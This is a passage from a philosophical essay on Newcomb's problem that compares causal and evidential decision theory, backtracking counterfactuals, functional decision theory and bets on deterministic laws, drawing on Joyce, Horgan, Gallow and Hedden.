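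U(a) = Σ_w P_a(w) × V(w)

Joyce's reason, which Gallow quotes from the 1999 book, is that to evaluate an act is "to ask what would happen were it to be done". The three formulas agree if every act would have a definite outcome and a few technical conditions hold. Skyrms had doubts about ordinary counterfactuals but accepted a version stated with explicitly non-backtracking ones. The theory can therefore use the non-backtracking reading without claiming that English speakers always do.

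Causal decision theorists still disagree about how to suppose an act. *The Faulty Signal Problem* criticises Lewis for using conditional probability within each hypothesis, because this still treats the agent as someone who produces evidence. It favours Jordan Howard Sobel's theory, which uses imaging throughout. The results in Eva, Shear and Fitelson's *Four Approaches to Supposition* (2022) give imaging some support. These results link conditional probability to belief revision, in which someone corrects her view of an unchanged world, and imaging to belief update, in which she adjusts her view to a change in the world. Acting changes the world, so update seems the better model for choice. But this won't persuade someone who thinks an agent should choose the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed.

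### The two parts of the evidence in Newcomb's problem

Joyce does not apply F and B to Newcomb's problem, but the calculation is short. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to one-box or two-box. Let c be that she one-boxes and e be that the million is in the closed box.

Before she chooses, P(e) is 0.5. P(e | c) is 0.99, so one-boxing raises the probability of the million by 0.49. But the contents of the box do not depend causally on her choice, so P_c(e) and P_not-c(e) are both 0.5. F is therefore 0, and B is the full 0.49.

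| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Two-boxing | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The causal values depend on how likely the agent thinks the million is, but two-boxing is always worth exactly $1,000 more. The evidential ranking favors one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Even a predictor who does barely better than chance can therefore supply enough backtracking evidence to outweigh a certain gain of $1,000.

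Causal decision theorists take this evidence into account when they form beliefs. Stalnaker says that an agent who has taken both boxes should bet that she won't get the million. With these figures, she should be 99% confident that the closed box is empty. But she has no reason to wish that she had one-boxed, because doing so would have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two recent arguments for causal decision theory. Bacon (2022) shows that only this theory maximises the expectation of an act's actual value, which he takes to be the basic guide to action. Evidential decision theorists can reject that premise. Nielsen (2024) shows that only causal decision theory respects the value of information, and this argument is harder to dismiss.

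Suppose the agent may look inside the closed box for free before she chooses. Once she knows what it contains, under both theories she should take both boxes, since this adds $1,000 either way. If the predictor can foresee this with the same 99% accuracy, then under evidential decision theory looking has an expected value of $11,000, while one-boxing without looking has an expected value of $990,000. An agent who follows that theory should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid free information about the box's contents. Under causal decision theory, she has no reason to pay anything, because looking does not change what is in the box.

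## The case for backtracking counterfactuals in choice, and the replies

A one-boxer can accept everything in "Causal Reasoning and Backtracking". She can agree that F is 0 and B is 0.49 in Newcomb's problem, and still think that B's value is an excellent reason to leave the $1,000. F and B measure two kinds of evidence, and showing which kind should guide choice requires a further premise.

Imaging doesn't supply that premise. Schwarz calls the imaging analysis "fairly empty", because the result depends on which worlds count as close. Take the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, with a 99% accurate predictor and an agent who thinks she is equally likely to choose either way. To suppose that she one-boxes, we move the probability of the two-boxing worlds to one-boxing worlds, which we can do in two obvious ways.

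| Two-boxing worlds | Probability | Destination if the box's contents stay fixed | Destination if the forecast's accuracy stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast right, box empty | 0.495 | One-boxing, box empty | One-boxing, million in box |
| Forecast wrong, million in box | 0.005 | One-boxing, million in box | One-boxing, box empty |

The worlds where the agent one-boxes and the million is there already have a probability of 0.495, and those where the agent one-boxes and it is not have 0.005. If we suppose that the agent one-boxes and keep the box's contents fixed, the probability of the million is 0.5, which is the causal probability. If we instead keep fixed whether the forecast is right, it is 0.99, the ordinary conditional probability.

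Joyce would keep the contents fixed, because the choice does not influence them. That is clearly right for measuring what the choice contributes as a cause. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether it is also right for deciding what to do.

### Horgan's argument

Suppose the predictor never errs, and a woman has taken both boxes and received $1,000. Gallow points out that many people can hear two incompatible claims about this case as true. One is that if she had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it, and she would have received $1,000,000. The other is that if she had one-boxed, the predictor would still have forecast two-boxing, and she would have received nothing.

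Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defends one-boxing with the backtracking reading. He accepts Lewis's view that context settles how to read a counterfactual, but he thinks Newcomb's problem is one of the special contexts that call for backtracking. If he is right, an agent can follow Gibbard and Harper's rule of asking what would happen if she performed each act and still one-box, because their formula then gives each act the same value as evidential decision theory does.

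Horgan's reason is that the agent knows she will almost certainly act as predicted, and knows this before she has any evidence about which act she will choose. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, quotes later essays in which Horgan calls this "act-independent knowledge". Whatever the prediction was, one of the two acts would prove it wrong. An agent who uses the non-backtracking reading has to give that act's outcome full weight, although she is nearly certain that she won't prove the prediction wrong. Horgan thinks she may disregard cases in which the prediction is wrong.

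He makes the same point about what an agent has the power to do. If she can't falsify the forecast, the only outcomes in her power are $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 from both, so she should take one. But he sets out a parallel argument for two-boxing. Since she can't change the contents, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't.

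thiagovscoelho objects that nobody could have act-independent knowledge of a match between forecast and act, because one would have to infer it from knowing both. This seems too strong. Someone can know from long experience that two clocks agree without knowing what time either of them shows.

*Two-boxing is irrational* adds that backtracking comes naturally to someone who has not yet decided. She can reasonably say "if I were to one-box, I would get a million", and it would be bizarre for her to say "if I were to one-box, I would get nothing". But the paper allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a non-backtracking reading for their formula, so the naturalness of the backtracking reading doesn't refute them.

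*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) shows that backtracking can also be made precise for causal models. In one example, Y is the sum of X and a background factor, and Z is the sum of X, Y and another background factor. The actual values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. If an intervention had made Y equal 3, X would still be 1 and Z would be 3. If we backtrack instead, we have to explain the higher Y by a change in X, in Y's background factor, or in both, and Z could be anywhere from 3 to 4. Someone who backtracks therefore has to say which parts of the past to change. In Newcomb's problem the predictor's record settles this, but few everyday choices have such a record.

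Causal decision theorists usually reply that the two counterfactuals are about different things. According to Gallow, the backtracking one describes what must have come before one-boxing, while the non-backtracking one describes what the agent controls, and she should choose by what she controls. John Martin Fischer went further and claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes, because they pay $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this fails. Fischer's claim is doubtful because, if the forecast would have been different had the agent chosen differently, comparing the acts under a single forecast doesn't compare what she would get from each.

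### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers also cite their winnings as evidence that two-boxing is irrational. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average, and two-boxers leave with $11,000.

Joyce answers this in his 1999 book through two characters, Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is a millionaire. Rachel says she isn't rich because she isn't the kind of person the predictor expects to refuse the money. She says the $1,000 was the most she was going to get, whatever she did. She can wish she were more like Irene without thinking that she should have refused it.

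The averages show the same kind of reversal as in Jacob's class, where crammers fail more often even though cramming helps. Two-boxers end up $1,000 richer than one-boxers among people whose closed box contains the million, and also among people whose closed box is empty. One-boxers are richer overall because nearly all of them have the million in their closed box.

A one-boxer can instead divide people by whether the forecast was right. When it was, which is 99% of the time, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. Causal decision theorists reject this comparison because whether the forecast is right depends partly on the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that two-boxing still comes out ahead under this division if one uses causal probabilities, but the one-boxer's objection was to using them.

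Causal decision theorists can explain much of the appeal of one-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can agree that it is rational, before the forecast, to cultivate a disposition to one-box, because doing so helps to bring about the million. They say that Newcomb's problem rewards people for a disposition to choose irrationally. Horgan's one-boxer has no good answer to the case in which she may look inside the closed box for free. The values she assigns match those of evidential decision theory, so she too should pay a large sum not to look.

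This makes two-boxing the more defensible choice, but it doesn't refute a one-boxer who accepts the drawbacks of that position. Horgan set out to defend one-boxing, but concluded that he couldn't show it to be the only rational choice. He came to call the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", in which two genuine principles of rationality conflict.

### Evidential reasoning without backtracking

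One can also argue for one-boxing without using counterfactuals. In "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981), Lewis says that one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by counterfactuals.

*Two-boxing is irrational* uses this remark against two-boxers. Its central principle is that an aim you can state only with "would" justifies an act only if it leads to an aim you can state without "would". Suppose a negotiator wants to make more than his rival would have made, and believes the rival would have made $1 million. This gives him the aim of making more than $1 million, which justifies working for a $2 million deal rather than taking an easy $900,000.

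A two-boxer wants more than she would get by one-boxing. Once she has decided, she believes the closed box is empty, so her plain aim is to get more than nothing. But all her evidence still indicates that she will get more than nothing if she one-boxes. She can reply that she also has the plain aim of owning the $1,000 in the open box, which she will achieve only by taking both boxes. Her opponent will say that she wants this money only as part of a larger total, which leaves their dispute unresolved.

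Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory also recommends two-boxing. Suppose an agent knows the beliefs and desires that cause both her choice and the forecast. By the Markov condition, she then learns nothing more about the forecast from her choice, so B, like F, is 0. If the predictor reads her inclinations with 99% accuracy, and she knows she is inclined to two-box, the probability of the million is 0.01 whatever she does. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, even when these values are calculated with conditional probabilities.

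Lewis and others objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of rational choice should cover them too. José Luis Bermúdez replies, in a passage that thiagovscoelho quotes, that an agent who feels the conflict between the two theories must already know her own probabilities and values, since she needs them to work out what each theory recommends. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Paul Horwich pointed out that she might know all this and still not know how her beliefs and desires produce her choice. The predictor might know more about that than she does.

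Even slight ignorance causes trouble, since a little backtracking evidence is enough to outweigh the certain $1,000. Eells later described a process of deliberation meant to remove the remaining evidence. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* objects that even if this process removed all evidence that doesn't reflect a causal connection, it would not always lead to the right act, because in some problems the right act is not better in every circumstance. Eells's defence works for many realistic cases, including some medical ones, but it doesn't make causal probabilities unnecessary.

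The defence also raises the question of what an agent may believe about her own acts. Isaac Levi held that a deliberating agent can't assign any probabilities to them. Joyce replied in 2002 that she can, although causal decision theory doesn't need her to. In a 2007 paper, he argued that if an agent regards herself as free, her beliefs about what she will do need not match the earlier evidence. Deciding to do something gives her new evidence that she will do it. Newcomb's problem can therefore be a real decision even if the predictor has an excellent record.

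The dispute with Levi affects F more than it affects the causal ranking of acts. Joyce's baseline for F depends on how likely the cause is, so an agent who calculates F for her own act needs a probability for that act, whereas she needs only P_c(e) for each act to rank them.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, recommends one-boxing on the basis of a different supposition. The agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure, the reasoning that takes her from her situation to a choice, had a different output. If the predictor runs the same procedure to make the forecast, both the forecast and the choice follow from that output, so a front-door path leads from the output to the million. She can hold fixed everything that happened before the predictor ran the procedure. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* accordingly limits an agent's control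 to what comes after the first run of her procedure. The difficulty is saying what it means for a fixed procedure to give an output that it doesn't in fact give.

A similar idea can lead to one-boxing within causal decision theory. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that present-day predictors could use statistical patterns to forecast well enough for the two theories to disagree, and that people should then take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect forecasts would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, an agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and cares about what the real person receives, one-boxing is equally likely to cause a gain of $1,000,000 or a loss of $1,000.

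In Joyce's terms, F is then positive, so this is no longer the standard problem. Neal's argument may explain why one-boxing seems so attractive when the predictor is nearly perfect. His case for two-boxing with ordinary predictors relies on causal intuitions that a committed one-boxer doesn't share.

### Deterministic laws

Non-backtracking counterfactuals face a separate difficulty if the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the laws and the initial conditions of the universe together fix everything that happens. If you had chosen otherwise, either some law would have been broken or the initial conditions would have been different. But your choice doesn't seem to influence the laws or the initial conditions.

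Lewis holds that if you had chosen differently, a small miracle, meaning a local violation of the actual laws, would have occurred shortly before the choice. Cian Dorr rejects such miracles and holds that the remote past would have been slightly different, back to the initial conditions. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, devised bets that cause trouble for both views. Gallow gives a simple version in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*. You are certain that determinism is true and that the universe began in a particular state, c.

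| | Initial conditions were c | Initial conditions were not c |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take bet 1. But suppose you use Dorr's counterfactuals to decide. If you are going to take bet 1, you will get $10, but if you had taken bet 2, the initial conditions would have been different and you would have got $11. If you are going to take bet 2, you will get $1, but if you had taken bet 1, you would have got nothing. Bet 2 looks $1 better either way, so causal decision theory recommends it.

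Lewis's view avoids this result because he keeps the remote past fixed. But suppose the bets are on whether a miracle ever occurs. Bet 1 pays $10 if none does and $0 if one does, while bet 2 pays $1 if none does and $11 if one does. The same reasoning then leads Lewis to take bet 2. Evidential decision theory recommends bet 1 in both cases, since you are certain of the past and the laws whichever bet you take. These cases therefore support Ahmed's position better than they support backtracking, which gives the wrong answer when the bet is about the past.

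Gallow keeps both intuitive claims, that the laws would have held and that the initial conditions would have been the same. He evaluates each counterfactual in a causal model and holds fixed whatever the choice doesn't influence. In a model of the choice, the initial conditions and the payout, the initial conditions stay at c when we change the choice to bet 2, so bet 2 pays $1. A separate model with the laws in place of the initial conditions gives the same result for the bet on miracles.

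Together, the two claims seem to imply that you would have made the same choice. Gallow blocks this inference by requiring that the variables in a model be able to vary independently. Your choice, the laws and the initial conditions can't vary independently, so no correct model contains all three, and one can't combine the two claims to reach that conclusion.

This solution conflicts with standard theories of counterfactuals, which do let us combine what would have been true in this way. It also leaves Gallow's theory with no answer about a bet on the laws and the initial conditions together. Gallow doubts that such a bet is a counterexample, because you may have control over a combination without controlling either part. For example, if you could toss a coin but don't, you can't choose whether it lands heads or whether it lands tails, but you can choose whether it does neither.

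Joyce's version of imaging runs into the same problem if both the exact initial conditions and the laws count as background factors. No world that matches the actual one on both contains a different choice, so there is no world to which imaging can move the probability. Fusco reports a more general challenge from Adam Elga. He argues that no way of supposing an act both gives the right answer about a bet on the laws and recommends two-boxing when the payoffs in Newcomb's problem depend on those laws. In a 2016 paper that Gallow cites, Joyce suggests that bets like Ahmed's are not genuine decisions. That would protect the theory, but it is in tension with his view that an agent facing a nearly perfect predictor does have a genuine decision.

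### Causal or counterfactual?

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a decision theory based on what would happen if you took each option is different from causal decision theory and better than it. In one of his examples, you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is about to break it. If you throw your own rock, it will knock the other one away and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but it would be pointless because the window will break anyway.

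Gallow replies that causal decision theorists never meant that people should try to be the cause of good results. They care about what an act influences, and in the window example, your throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. He shows that all the founders of the theory either used counterfactuals or accepted a version that uses them. Hedden's only objection to Joyce's theory is that it is called "causal", so this part of the dispute is mostly about terminology.

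Hedden also uses a pair of bets on Q, the claim that the laws and the initial state of the universe entail that you take bet A. Bet A wins you $1 if Q is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Bet B wins you $10 if Q is true and loses you $1 if it is false. You are almost certain that the laws are deterministic, so you expect to win $1 if you take A and lose $1 if you take B. Hedden thinks causal decision theory recommends B, because B has the better payoff whether Q is true or false and you have no control over Q.

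Gallow answers that Q can't be true if you take B, so the $10 prize is impossible and B is not better in every case. If the counterfactuals allow Lewis's small miracles, the advice depends on p, your probability of taking A. If you are going to take B, then had you taken A, a miracle would have made Q false and you would have lost $10. The expected value of A is therefore 11p − 10 and that of B is −1, so A is better only if p is above 9/11. Advice about a bet that depends on how likely you are to take it is odd, but Hedden's own theory gives the same advice if it uses the same counterfactuals.
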